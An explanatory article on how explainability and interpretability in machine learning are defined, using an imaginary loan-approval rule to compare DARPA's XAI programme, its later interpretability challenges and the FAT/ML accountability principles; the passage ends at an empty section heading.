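# Definitions of explainability and interpretability in machine learning

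## The terms, and what a formal definition would have to settle

People want explainability and interpretability from artificial intelligence so that they can find out why a system did what it did. The demand grew as machine learning spread into decisions about jobs, parole and credit, because even their builders cannot follow how many of the programs that make or advise on those decisions work. Broadly, explainability covers any means of making the reasons for a system's behaviour understandable to people, and interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model works. Transparency, which often appears beside them in laws and ethics codes, means making information about a system available to those concerned, whether or not they can understand it.

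Those definitions are loose, and many specialists use the words differently. Mittelstadt warns at the start of *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the field has no broadly agreed definitions and that the chapter's own conventions may contradict other work.

### A model small enough to read

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns an output, such as a prediction or a decision. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write this function as *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*), where *x* is the input and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training sets those numbers from data. After that, the function is fixed and treats the same input the same way every time.

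Take an imaginary bank whose model looks at three yes/no facts about each applicant: stable income (I), no missed payments (P) and a guarantor (G), meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not. The model follows one rule:

approve if I and (P or G)

A training procedure could arrive at that rule from records of past loans, perhaps as a score with two points for a stable income, one for a clean payment record, one for a guarantor, and approval at three points or more. The score and the rule give the same decision for all eight possible kinds of applicant. The score's four parameters are the three weights and the threshold.

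An applicant has a stable income, has missed payments and has no guarantor. She scores two points, and the model refuses her.

Anyone can keep four numbers in mind. When the Chinese company Moonshot introduced its open model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it said the model had 2.8 trillion parameters. Publishing those parameters is a kind of transparency, but nobody could learn from reading them why the model wrote one sentence and not another. A model is called a *black box* when people cannot follow how it works.

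A model can be a black box because it is complex or because it is secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin thinks, based on the documentation, that people could understand the model if the company published it. The imaginary bank could make its own model this kind of black box by keeping four numbers secret.

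Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, adds technical illiteracy to the sources of opacity. A customer who cannot read a formula does not understand a model that its programmer finds obvious, so whether a model is a black box depends partly on who is trying to understand it.

### Explaining afterwards, or building something readable

Expert systems of the 1970s such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on infections, could explain a conclusion by printing an English translation of the rules they had used, as Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. This method does not work for large trained networks, because they contain learned numbers instead of rules supplied by human experts.

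There are two broad ways to get something like it back. One is to train whatever model performs best and analyse it afterwards, which produces a *post hoc explanation*. Often the analyst builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first, and Rudin observes that the word "explanation" now most often means such an imitation. The other way is to restrict the model from the start so that people can follow its decision process directly, which produces an *inherently interpretable model*. The bank's rule is one, and real ones can be nearly as short. The CORELS algorithm produced a list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, that predicts re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

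The bank's model is also small enough to show how an imitation can go wrong. Suppose the bank keeps its rule secret, and two outside analysts watch its decisions and each propose a simpler rule. Analyst A proposes "approve if I and P", and Analyst B proposes "approve if I".

| Stable income | No missed payments | Guarantor | Bank's model | A's imitation | B's imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
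| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | **refuse** | approve |
| yes | no | no (the applicant) | refuse | refuse | **approve** |
| no | either | either (four cases) | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Each imitation matches the model in seven cases out of eight, so they score the same on a simple count of agreement. But B's rule is wrong about the one person asking for an explanation, because it would have given her the loan. A's rule correctly refuses her but leaves out the guarantor, and a guarantor may well be her easiest way to get a loan.

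An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model does, and its *plausibility* is how convincing it seems to people. An explanation can have one without the other. "Refused for missed payments" sounds like something a bank would do, so A's rule may well convince the applicant even though it is wrong about the model.

Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local explanation* gives the reasons for one decision, while a *global explanation* describes how the model decides in general. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) use a rejected loan application as an example of the local kind. They suggest that local explanations suit someone who needs a justification for a specific decision, and global ones suit a scientist or someone looking for bias.

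The distinction matters a great deal for big models but hardly at all for the bank's model, where anyone who knows the rule can work out each decision. Mittelstadt notes that a person can grasp an entire model at once only when it is fairly simple, with few features and few interactions between them. For anything larger, people have to settle for understanding a part of the model or a single output.

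### Several true answers to "why?"

The applicant asks the bank why it refused her. Even though the rule is this short and nothing is hidden, the bank could give more than one correct answer.

A clerk could tell the applicant that the bank requires a stable income plus either a clean payment record or a guarantor, and that she has only the income. The clerk could instead tell her that she would have got the loan with a guarantor. This second explanation is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. She would also have got the loan if she had never missed a payment, which is a change of exactly the same size, and nothing in the model makes either explanation more real than the other.

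Another reply is that missed payments and the lack of a guarantor were together enough for the bank to refuse the application, whatever her income. That is also true, and it has a different use, because it shows her that her income played no part in the refusal. The bank could also offer a *feature attribution*, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to the output, though there is more than one way to calculate these numbers. A more senior employee might answer that past borrowers with two points defaulted too often, if the training data showed that.

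Some answers, such as "Your income is unstable", are plainly false. "You missed payments" is harder to classify. The applicant would have got the loan if she hadn't missed payments, so the answer passes an ordinary test for a cause. But the bank lends to people who have missed payments if they have a guarantor, and an applicant who was told only about the missed payments could fairly feel misled when she found that out.

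Part of the difficulty is that a request for an explanation can mean different things. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, separates requests for a reason ("why?") from requests for a contrast ("why not?"), a hypothetical ("what if?"), a feasible change ("how do I?") and a general pattern. The builders of MYCIN had met the same problem decades earlier. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, their account of the project, describes simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information about the patient was available and what had come up earlier in the conversation. MYCIN could therefore answer the wrong question even though it had access to all its rules.

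### How people in the field use the words

Much of this would be manageable if specialists at least agreed on which term went with which kind of answer. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work on software that handles human language, ten in industry and five at universities. In the interviews, held from December 2023 to September 2024, they asked each person to define "explainability" and "interpretability" and say whether the two differ.

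Ten of the 15 interviewees tied explainability to a model's outputs, meaning why it made a particular prediction, regardless of its internals. Ten tied interpretability to the internals, regardless of any particular output. These answers suggest an emerging convention, but seven interviewees also said the terms are interchangeable, so at least two of those seven must also have tied interpretability to the internals. Perhaps unexpectedly, the interviewees from industry were more consistent than the academics. Some interviewees said the ambiguous terminology was one of the obstacles to using these methods.

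This is a small group from one branch of AI, and the team approached 94 people to recruit it, so the counts aren't reliable estimates of proportions in the field. They do show that people with at least two years' experience in the area can tend toward the same view without all agreeing.

Published work is no more consistent. Zhong finds three positions in the literature: that interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the words mean the same thing. Gambhir and colleagues, writing for physicists, distinguish the terms differently. For them, interpretability concerns a model's structure, and explainability is the ability to connect what the model has learned with existing knowledge of the subject.

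Whether the bank's model is explainable depends on the definition. By the majority usage in the interviews it is, because a clerk can account for the refusal. The definition that Gambhir and colleagues use, if applied to lending instead of physics, would also require some link between the rule and what lenders know about who repays. If an explanation is a second model that imitates the first, as in the usage Rudin describes, the bank has no explanation and doesn't need one. Standards bodies have official definitions, but a bank that promised "explainable" lending would still have to say which definition it meant.

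### What a formal definition would have to fix

A *formal definition* is precise enough that two people who apply it to the same model and the same explanation must reach the same verdict. Accuracy has such a definition, so two people who score a model on the same test cases get the same number. Doshi-Velez and Kim call a system interpretable if it can be explained or presented to people "in understandable terms". This is sensible, but two people could still disagree about what is understandable. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They also argue that rigorous research on fairness and privacy flourished because researchers in those fields formalised their criteria, which is a reason to want a formal definition here too.

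For explanations, such a definition would have to settle four matters, and the definitions now in circulation differ on all of them.

A formal definition would have to settle **what is explained**, which could be a decision, a model or a whole system. The remark about the guarantor explains one decision and leaves most of the rule unstated. The rule explains the model. Neither would reveal that a clerk had typed another customer's missed payments into the applicant's file, because that mistake happened in the system around the model, which includes the data, the staff and any route of appeal. Mittelstadt reports a scheme from the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute that lists six kinds of explanation. One gives the rationale for a decision, and the others cover such things as who is responsible for the system and what data went into it.

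A formal definition would have to specify who the explanation is for. "I and (P or G)" is a complete explanation for a programmer but may mean nothing to the applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim point to the user's expertise and also to the time available. Someone deciding at a hospital bedside needs an explanation they can understand quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. If a definition asks only for something "understandable", people will assume different audiences.

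**What relation the explanation must bear to the model.** The explanation might have to be the model itself, or match the model's outputs, or match them most of the time, in which case A's and B's imitations could both qualify. Even a perfect match may not be enough. Suppose the bank's customers with guarantors all happen to own their homes, and no other customers do. Then "approve if I and (P or homeowner)" reproduces every decision the bank makes, although the model doesn't use home ownership. Rudin points out more generally that an explanation can perform almost identically to a black box while using completely different features. The homeowner rule therefore passes if the definition requires only matching outputs, but fails if it requires an account of what the model computes.

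A formal definition would have to settle which test decides whether an explanation succeeds. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe several tests, which can give opposite results. In one, people see an explanation and a new input and have to predict the model's output. In another, they see an explanation, an input and an output and have to say what change to the input would produce a different output. An applicant who knows only that a guarantor would have got her the loan does well on the second test, at least for her own case, but badly on the first, because she doesn't know how the model treats a person without a stable income. In a third test, people choose the better of two explanations, which could easily favour a plausible explanation over a faithful one. Other tests involve no people and measure a property such as the number of conditions in a rule, on the assumption that shorter is clearer.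 By that standard B's imitation, with its single condition, scores better than the bank's actual rule. Researchers can also judge an explanation by its effect on somebody's work, for instance by checking whether loan officers who have it catch more of the model's mistakes than those who don't.

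## DARPA's definition: explanations that help a user decide when to rely on a system

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, judged explanations by their effect on a system's users. Its explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. David Gunning created the programme and managed it until 2019. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha define explainable systems as ones that can explain their rationale to a human user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in the future.

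Most people would expect only the first item on that list, and the other two require much more. A loan officer at the imaginary bank who has read the rule "approve if I and (P or G)" knows why the model refused the applicant and can work out what it will do with anyone else who applies. But she doesn't know when the model is wrong, so even a completely readable model can fall short of DARPA's definition. Suppose many of the bank's guarantors turn out to have no money. The model will then approve too many people who have missed payments, and she couldn't tell this from the rule. She also needs to know the model's record, for instance that loans that depend on a guarantor default three times as often as the others.

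### Who the explanation is for

Gunning and Aha give two reasons why DARPA called the programme "explainable" AI rather than interpretable, comprehensible or transparent AI. DARPA wanted to make systems understandable through effective explanations, and the researchers wanted to use what psychologists and other social scientists already knew about how people explain things.

DARPA intended its explanations for end users, meaning people who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. Gunning and Aha's examples include an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to investigate further, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle along a route and needs to understand how it makes decisions in order to use it well on later missions. At the bank, the end user would be a loan officer who sees the model's recommendation and then decides. The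 applicant wouldn't count as an end user because she has no choice about whether to rely on the model.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for researchers who might apply for funding, Gunning (2016) listed six questions that a user has when deciding whether to rely on a system: why it did what it did, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it and how to correct an error. DARPA treated the last question as optional. Gunning put "perhaps" in brackets after it, and the evaluation plan offered "extra credit" for it.

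DARPA's aim was *appropriate trust*, which means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. An explanation can increase trust without making it more appropriate. Suppose the bank's model makes the wrong recommendation on 20 of every 100 applications. An officer who always follows it gets 80 right. A more sceptical officer overrules it 20 times, and the model was wrong in 15 of those cases, so she gets 90 right. An explanation that persuaded her to stop overruling the model would increase her trust but reduce her correct decisions from 90 to 80, so it would be a bad explanation by DARPA's standard, even if she liked it.

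### What had to be accurate

DARPA asked for models that are more explainable and still have a high level of "learning performance". A common paraphrase, that DARPA wanted highly accurate explanations, misstates this goal. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on the programme, gives prediction accuracy as an example of learning performance, and Gunning and Aha explain the phrase in the same way. At the bank, learning performance would be how often the model correctly predicts whether someone will repay. This is separate from whether "refused for missed payments" is a correct account of the model's rule.

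DARPA worried about prediction accuracy because it assumed that more explainable systems would be less accurate. A chart in the 2016 briefing shows prediction accuracy on one axis and explainability on the other. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is at the accurate but unexplainable end, and decision trees are at the opposite end. Gunning and Aha call the chart "notional", so it illustrates an assumed trade-off rather than measurements. Rudin, among others, disputes that the trade-off exists.

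DARPA's definition doesn't explicitly require an explanation to be faithful to the model. Under the definition, an unfaithful explanation is a problem mainly because it is likely to mislead a user sooner or later. Gunning and Aha report that one team DARPA funded, at the University of California, Berkeley, nonetheless regarded generating accurate explanations of a model's behaviour as one of its two key challenges.

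### Three technical strategies

DARPA expected researchers to improve explainability in three ways. The first, which it called *deep explanation*, was to change deep learning so that a network learns features people can recognise or produces explanations along with its answers. For example, a team led by Raytheon BBN matched individual artificial neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so its system could explain that it had identified a bicycle because it had detected both.

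Gunning and Aha also mention a looser version, in which researchers train a second network to write explanations without identifying the features that the original network uses. Such an explanation could satisfy a user but be wrong about what the original network relied on. Gunning's 2017 update includes a sample explanation that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. A network trained on birdwatchers' descriptions could produce the same sentence even if the network that classified the photograph had relied on the tree bark behind the bird.

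Another strategy was to train *interpretable models*, which have more structure from the start, such as lists of rules or models of cause and effect. The bank's rule is a model of this kind. DARPA therefore used "interpretable" narrowly, for one of several ways to make a system explainable.

The remaining strategy, *model induction*, is to experiment with a black box and infer a simpler model that imitates it, much as Analysts A and B did with the bank's model. A team led by Charles River Analytics took a more invasive approach, looking inside a network to find how it represented concepts that people would recognise. The team ran experiments with those concepts included or removed, and built a causal model of the effects.

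The strategies produce very different outputs: a sentence, a list of rules, or a model that imitates another. Because DARPA defined explainability by what the user gains, it could fund all of the strategies without deciding which outputs were really explanations.

### How DARPA planned to measure success

Eleven teams built explainable systems, each with a model and an interface for presenting the explanations. The 2016 briefing listed expected funding of $800,000 to $2 million a year for each team. Five teams worked only on data analytics, which included picking out events of interest in video, and three worked only on autonomous systems such as simulated drones. The other three worked on both. A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the US Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

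In the psychology team's account, an explanation changes the user's mental model, meaning the user's picture of how the system operates. A better mental model helps the user do the task, and over time the user learns when to rely on the system. Gunning and Aha list five measures of an explanation's effectiveness, which roughly follow these steps. The loan examples are imaginary.

| Measure | What it records | Example at the bank |
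|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Whether the explanation meets criteria for a good one | A reviewer checks it against a list |
| Explanation satisfaction | The user's own rating of how complete, useful and accurate it is | The loan officer fills in a questionnaire |
| Mental model understanding | Whether the user understands the system and can predict what it will do in new situations | The officer predicts the model's recommendation for ten new applicants |
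| User task performance | Whether the user succeeds at the task | The officer's loan decisions turn out well |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Whether the user knows when to trust the system and when not to | The officer overrules the model mostly when it is wrong |

The satisfaction measure is largely a test of plausibility, so Analyst A's rule might do very well on it.

Asking users to predict a system's decisions comes closer to testing faithfulness, but an unfaithful explanation can pass that test too. An officer who believed the homeowner rule would predict every decision correctly until she met a case such as a homeowner with a stable income, missed payments and no guarantor. The phrase "new situations" covers such a homeowner, but the experiment's designer has to think of including one.

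The evaluation plan compared four conditions. Some people would use a system that explained everything it did, and others would use the same system with the explanations switched off. A third condition had partial explanations, so that researchers could tell which parts mattered. In the control condition, people would use a standard state-of-the-art system without explanations. The control was necessary because making a model explainable might also make it less accurate. Explanations could then help people use the new system but still leave them worse off than with the standard one.

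### What happened

About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment, in person or by video call, and the other 10,800 did one on their own, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks.

Despite all this testing, the programme didn't produce a ranking of explanation methods. DARPA had planned for the teams to test their systems on common problems in the second phase, but dropped the idea after deciding that exploring many approaches in many areas would be more valuable. That may well have been right for a research programme, but it made the results hard to compare. If one team's explanations help people understand a strategy game and another's help them check answers about photographs, nobody can say which team explains better.

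DARPA asked the psychology team to summarise existing theories of explanation, turn them into a computational model and check that model against the other teams' results. The team summarised the theories and produced descriptive models that helped researchers design their studies, but the people who ran the programme said the computational model proved "a bridge too far".

This failure matters more for the definition of explainability than anything else in the programme. According to the 2016 briefing, the computational model was supposed to predict the quality and effectiveness of explanations. If it had worked, people could have estimated how effective an explanation would be without running an experiment, and two people who entered the same information would have got the same estimate. This would have brought DARPA's definition much closer to a formal one.

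Despite its name, the programme's Explanation Scoring System grades the design of user studies, including the choice of task and participants, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. Eric Vorm's evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory developed it. A high score means that a study is a good test, even if the explanation it tests is useless.

The programme's managers reported some evidence that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance, contrary to the supposed trade-off between explainability and performance. Explanations probably give the system extra feedback during training, which helps it learn more useful representations of the world. The managers warned that this may not happen in every case, and that researchers still had to work out when it does.

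The managers also concluded that there was no universal solution. They expected explainable AI to need different explanations for different users, just as a doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. In 2021 they thought a system that could adjust its explanations to a wide range of users was still far off. Today's language models can reword an explanation for almost anyone, but rewording doesn't make an explanation faithful to how the system reached its output.

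The managers took note of the Berkeley team's finding that letting users give a system advice increased their trust in it beyond what explanations achieved. But DARPA was looking for appropriate trust, so an increase in trust isn't necessarily an improvement.

### One study in detail

A team at Oregon State University wanted to help people decide when to let an AI system act for them. *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes an experiment the team ran and the studies that followed.

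The researchers built a simple strategy game called 4-Towers, which let them control what actions were possible. An AI agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and must choose which quadrant to attack to get the highest score. The agent learned to play through reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards for good results.

The 124 participants each saw one of four versions:

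- no explanations
- saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the game that the agent was focusing on
- reward bars, which show how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each possible action
- both saliency maps and reward bars

After a tutorial, the participants predicted what the agent would do for each of 14 decisions. After each prediction, they saw what the agent did, with any explanation their version included, and commented on it. At the end of the two-hour session, they described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

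The participants who saw both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw none. Neither kind alone produced a significant improvement. Reward bars were more helpful than saliency maps for predicting the agent's decisions. But in all four groups the success rate varied a lot from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group got better over time.

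The team found no clear winner, and it isn't obvious what would have counted as one. There is more reason to include the saliency maps if the goal is for people to have a good general understanding of the agent than if they only need to predict its next move. DARPA's list includes both goals in a single item, "mental model understanding".

Dodge and colleagues suspected that people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the agent because the agent didn't have a coherent model of the game. They therefore built a new agent that plays a game based on StarCraft II and predicts the consequences of its possible actions several steps ahead. In a study of 22 students with no expertise in AI, they compared explanations of this agent with explanations of one that doesn't look ahead. The 11 students with the planning agent made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations,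 while the other 11 made 20. The study was small, and it measured how much the students used the explanations, not whether they understood the agent correctly.

The researchers then tried changing how people used the explanations. They adapted the after-action review, a procedure the US Army devised in the 1970s, in which people compare what should have happened with what did happen and discuss why. In a further experiment, everyone saw the same explanations, but only some people followed the adapted procedure. Those who did found more of the flaws in the agent's reasoning, and a larger share of the flaws they reported were real.

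### Is the effect on users the right test?

The best argument for DARPA's approach is that people want explanations for a purpose, and an explanation that doesn't serve that purpose has failed, even if it is true. Gunning and Aha say that early AI systems could print the steps of their reasoning but didn't give users the understanding they needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings isn't a sufficient explanation.

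Oregon State's planning agent is an even clearer example. It makes each decision by searching a branching tree of possible futures, and Dodge and colleagues point out that the full tree is a sound and complete explanation of the decision. The tree is therefore completely faithful and would satisfy a definition that required only faithfulness. But it is huge, and the team had to try several designs before finding a way to display part of it that people could use.

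Testing explanations on people can also reveal problems that experts would miss. Participants who saw only saliency maps, which show what the agent was focusing on, did not write significantly better descriptions than participants who saw no explanation. A panel of AI researchers might well have approved these maps, since they sound useful.

This kind of definition is hard to apply because nobody can tell whether an explanation meets it without running an experiment. Gunning and Aha say it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, but that researchers have to find out how well explanations help people. That takes a lot of time. The 4-Towers experiment took nearly 250 hours of participants' time, and it covered one agent in one simple game.

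The results may not last, either. The bank might find in a test that its explanations help loan officers make better decisions, then the next year retrain the model, hire less experienced officers and start using the model for mortgages. The old test would still be some evidence that the explanations work, but the bank couldn't be sure without a new one. Oregon State's experiment with after-action reviews suggests that even a change in office procedure could make a difference, because how much the same explanations helped people depended on how they used them.

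Medicines have the same problem, but doctors don't have to repeat a clinical trial for every patient because they know something about which differences between patients matter. Researchers would need similar knowledge about explanations. The psychology team tried to provide it with a computational model, but couldn't build one.

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't always settle whether a model is explainable, because DARPA's definition doesn't specify how much an explanation has to help or what to conclude if the five measures give conflicting results. If officers like an explanation and understand the model better, but their decisions don't improve, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model is explainable. The definition gives researchers a good idea of what to test, but it isn't formal.

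### What DARPA has funded since

DARPA has continued to fund work on explainability, although it doesn't always use that word or mean the same thing by it. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports on CLARA, a programme that DARPA launched in February 2026 to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, meaning software that draws conclusions by logic and can prove them. DARPA wants these systems to have "strong logical explainability". This standard is very different from the XAI programme's, because a computer can check a proof whether or not any user finds it helpful.

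A larger effort came out of the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for DARPA to lead a programme on AI interpretability, the control of AI systems and their robustness against attack. DARPA was to work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) sets out the research challenges they agreed on. DARPA published the challenges on 1 June, asked universities what they could contribute, and received nearly 130 responses.

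DARPA now defines AI interpretability as the science of making AI systems' behaviour, decisions and impacts understandable to humans, which is at least as broad as what it used to call explainability. DARPA's goal is "operational interpretability", which requires methods that are suited to particular users' roles, verifiable by people and usable on a large scale. It also wants researchers to evaluate these methods with rigorous benchmarks based on real missions.

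The biggest difference from the earlier programme is the attention to faithfulness. DARPA says that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, and it wants testable claims about which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision. The claim that the bank's model uses home ownership would fail such a test, because changing an applicant's home ownership wouldn't change the decision. DARPA also warns that automating explanations could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" and lead people to trust systems too much, so it wants continuous checks on automated explanations.

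The other interpretability challenges reflect how AI has changed since 2017. One is to find the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model. Another is to explain why an AI agent took a sequence of actions, including how it formed its goals, made plans, used tools and updated its memory. A third is to evaluate scientific work by AI systems with more knowledge than human experts.

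The organisers of AI Forge cut the interpretability challenges from five to two for the second round, and moved the evaluation of scientific work to a separate category. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, a page on the programme's website, lists the two challenges as predicting emerging failures and establishing what caused them. These are close to two of the questions in Gunning's 2016 briefing, about when a system fails and how to correct an error.

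The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, which reproduces a government announcement, gives a figure of $40 million for all of AI Forge's subjects, not only interpretability. When DARPA asked universities for responses, it expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more and to last up to a year. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a first-round limit of $1.5 million per project and lists 129 participating institutions, but no active projects or published results.

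## The FAT/ML definition: explanations owed to the people affected

DARPA's definition leaves out the imaginary bank's applicant, because she has no say in whether to rely on the model. A definition that includes her came from the workshop series Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML). Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas organised the first workshop, which was held on 12 December 2014 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

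At the start of 2014, President Obama called for a review of big data. The officials who carried it out warned that automated decisions could discriminate even if nobody intended them to, and that opaque ones threatened people's autonomy. Hardt and Barocas (2014) took up that warning in their workshop announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. They asked researchers how to design models that are powerful but easy to interpret, and how to test existing models for compliance with a policy.

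The workshops grew into a conference, now called ACM FAccT. It first met on 23 and 24 February 2018 at New York University's law school, and brought computer scientists together with lawyers, social scientists and policymakers. The fifth workshop, FAT/ML 2018, was held in Stockholm that July. The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name just after its 2020 meeting in Barcelona. The 2026 conference was in Montreal.

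### Five principles

The FAT/ML community's definition of explainability is one item in a short list of principles. Thirteen researchers drafted the list in July 2016 at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. Four of them later sat on the conference's seven-member executive committee. In the final version, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues start from the idea that a human is always ultimately responsible for what an algorithm decides. They call for:

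- responsibility: people harmed by a decision have a visible way to seek redress, and someone inside the organisation has the job of putting things right promptly
- explainability: the organisation can explain decisions, and the data behind them, to the people concerned
- accuracy: developers identify and record sources of error and uncertainty
- auditability: outsiders can examine and criticise how the algorithm behaves
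- fairness: decisions don't have discriminatory or unjust effects on different groups

The draft in *Data, Responsibly* (2016), the seminar report edited by Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues, had two more principles, one on privacy and one on experiments on people. Diakopoulos and colleagues dropped them because other documents already covered both topics well.

Under the explainability principle, organisations must be able to explain algorithmic decisions, and any data driving them, to end users and other stakeholders "in non-technical terms". The bank could not meet this requirement by giving the applicant the formula "I and (P or G)", but it could easily translate the formula into ordinary English.

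The mention of data matters because the data can be wrong. If a clerk had typed another customer's missed payments into the applicant's file, the applicant would find the mistake only if the bank told her which facts it had used.

### The Social Impact Statement

Diakopoulos and colleagues propose that developers write a Social Impact Statement to show how they are following the principles. Developers would revisit it at least three times (during design, before launch and after launch) and publish it at launch.

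For explainability, developers answer three questions: who their users and stakeholders are, how much of the system they can explain to them, and how much they can disclose about their data sources. The suggested steps include planning how to explain decisions to the people subject to them, possibly with an automated explanation for each decision. Developers should also let people see the data stored about them and give them a way to change it. If the system uses machine learning, developers should consider a directly interpretable model and describe how, when and why they collected the training data.

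A bank that followed all these steps would tell the applicant a great deal. But a developer could honestly answer "how much can you explain?" with "very little," even though the principle calls for developers to ensure that they can explain decisions. Diakopoulos and colleagues don't say how much explanation is enough.

### Why the wording is vague

Diakopoulos and colleagues say they left some terms "purposefully under-specified" so that the principles would apply broadly, and that applying them well means understanding them in a specific context. They had in mind uses ranging from changing prices to criminal sentencing. A shopper who sees a higher price for a flight and a defendant facing a longer sentence probably need very different explanations, and a definition strict enough for the defendant might be unreasonably strict for the shopper.

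The principles have lasted partly because they are so adaptable. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes them. The disadvantage of this adaptability is that two people can read the explainability principle and the same letter from the bank and disagree about whether the letter complies.

Another working group at the Dagstuhl seminar, which included two of the people who drafted the principles, discussed what it means for an algorithm to explain its decisions. It decided that an explanation should be understandable, manageable, consistent, sound, complete and minimal. The published principle includes only something like the first of these requirements.

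The six properties wouldn't have made a formal definition either, because the group's summary doesn't define them and some of them conflict. For example, "You would have got the loan with a guarantor" is closer to minimal than the full rule, but less complete. The group also listed possible goals for an explanation, including stopping the recipient from feeling bad about the decision, which a false explanation could also do.

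### How this differs from DARPA's definition

| | DARPA's programme | FAT/ML principles |
|---|---|---|
| What is explained | A system's reasons, strengths, weaknesses and future behaviour | Decisions and the data behind them |
| Who it is for | People who rely on the system | Users and other stakeholders, including people who never chose to use the system |
| Relation to the model | Not specified | Not specified |
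| Test of success | Experiments on users | None |

The accuracy principle covers errors in the algorithm and its data, not in explanations of them, so it does not require explanations to be faithful.

The definitions also differ in purpose. DARPA wanted to help people use a system well. For Diakopoulos and colleagues, accountability includes an obligation to report, explain or justify decisions, so the bank owes the applicant an explanation even if it improves no one's performance. In *How to Hold Algorithms Accountable* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2016), Diakopoulos and Friedler give the example of risk scores in criminal cases. Explaining the scores to defendants and their lawyers would help them challenge apparent mistakes or faulty data.

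According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), people who build a system want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while people subject to its decisions are more likely to ask whether it is treating them fairly or what they could do differently next time.

Those last two questions can need different answers. If the applicant wants a loan next month, the most useful thing to tell her may be that a guarantor would be enough. If the missed payments belong to somebody else, that advice is harmful, because she might find a guarantor and never discover the error. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, writes that to challenge or appeal against a decision, people need to know how the system reached it, and that most research on explainable AI is concerned with letting people assess whether decisions are justified. An explanation meant for an appeal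 has to include the facts that might be wrong, even if other facts are easier to change.

### Why auditing is a separate principle

Diakopoulos and colleagues make auditability a separate principle from explainability, although an organisation that explains its decisions might seem to have already let people check them. They don't say why, but the steps they recommend make the reasons fairly clear.

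Auditors need things that would be of little use to someone who wants to know why she didn't get a loan. Developers should provide an API that lets outside software send test cases to the system and record its responses. They should also make sample training data available if an audit requires it, and their terms of service should allow researchers to run automated audits.

Auditors can also find problems that no individual explanation would reveal. Suppose recent immigrants to the imaginary bank's city rarely know anyone who could act as a guarantor. Even if the bank gave every immigrant it refused a true and clear explanation, none of them would learn that it refuses immigrants twice as often as other people with the same income and payment record. Finding that pattern requires comparing many decisions.

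An explanation comes from the organisation that made the decision, which may have reasons to make itself look good. An audit gives outsiders evidence that doesn't depend on the organisation's honesty.

Companies often object that audits would expose trade secrets. Diakopoulos and Friedler suggest private audits, like those accountants carry out, where public ones aren't possible. A 2016 blog post about a related proposal, *accountable algorithms*, recommends designing systems around invariants, which are facts about a system that stay true whatever the input. For example, if a bank had designed its system to allow it, overseers could establish that changing an applicant's race never changes the bank's decision, without learning the rest of the decision rule.

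### Can people use what they see?

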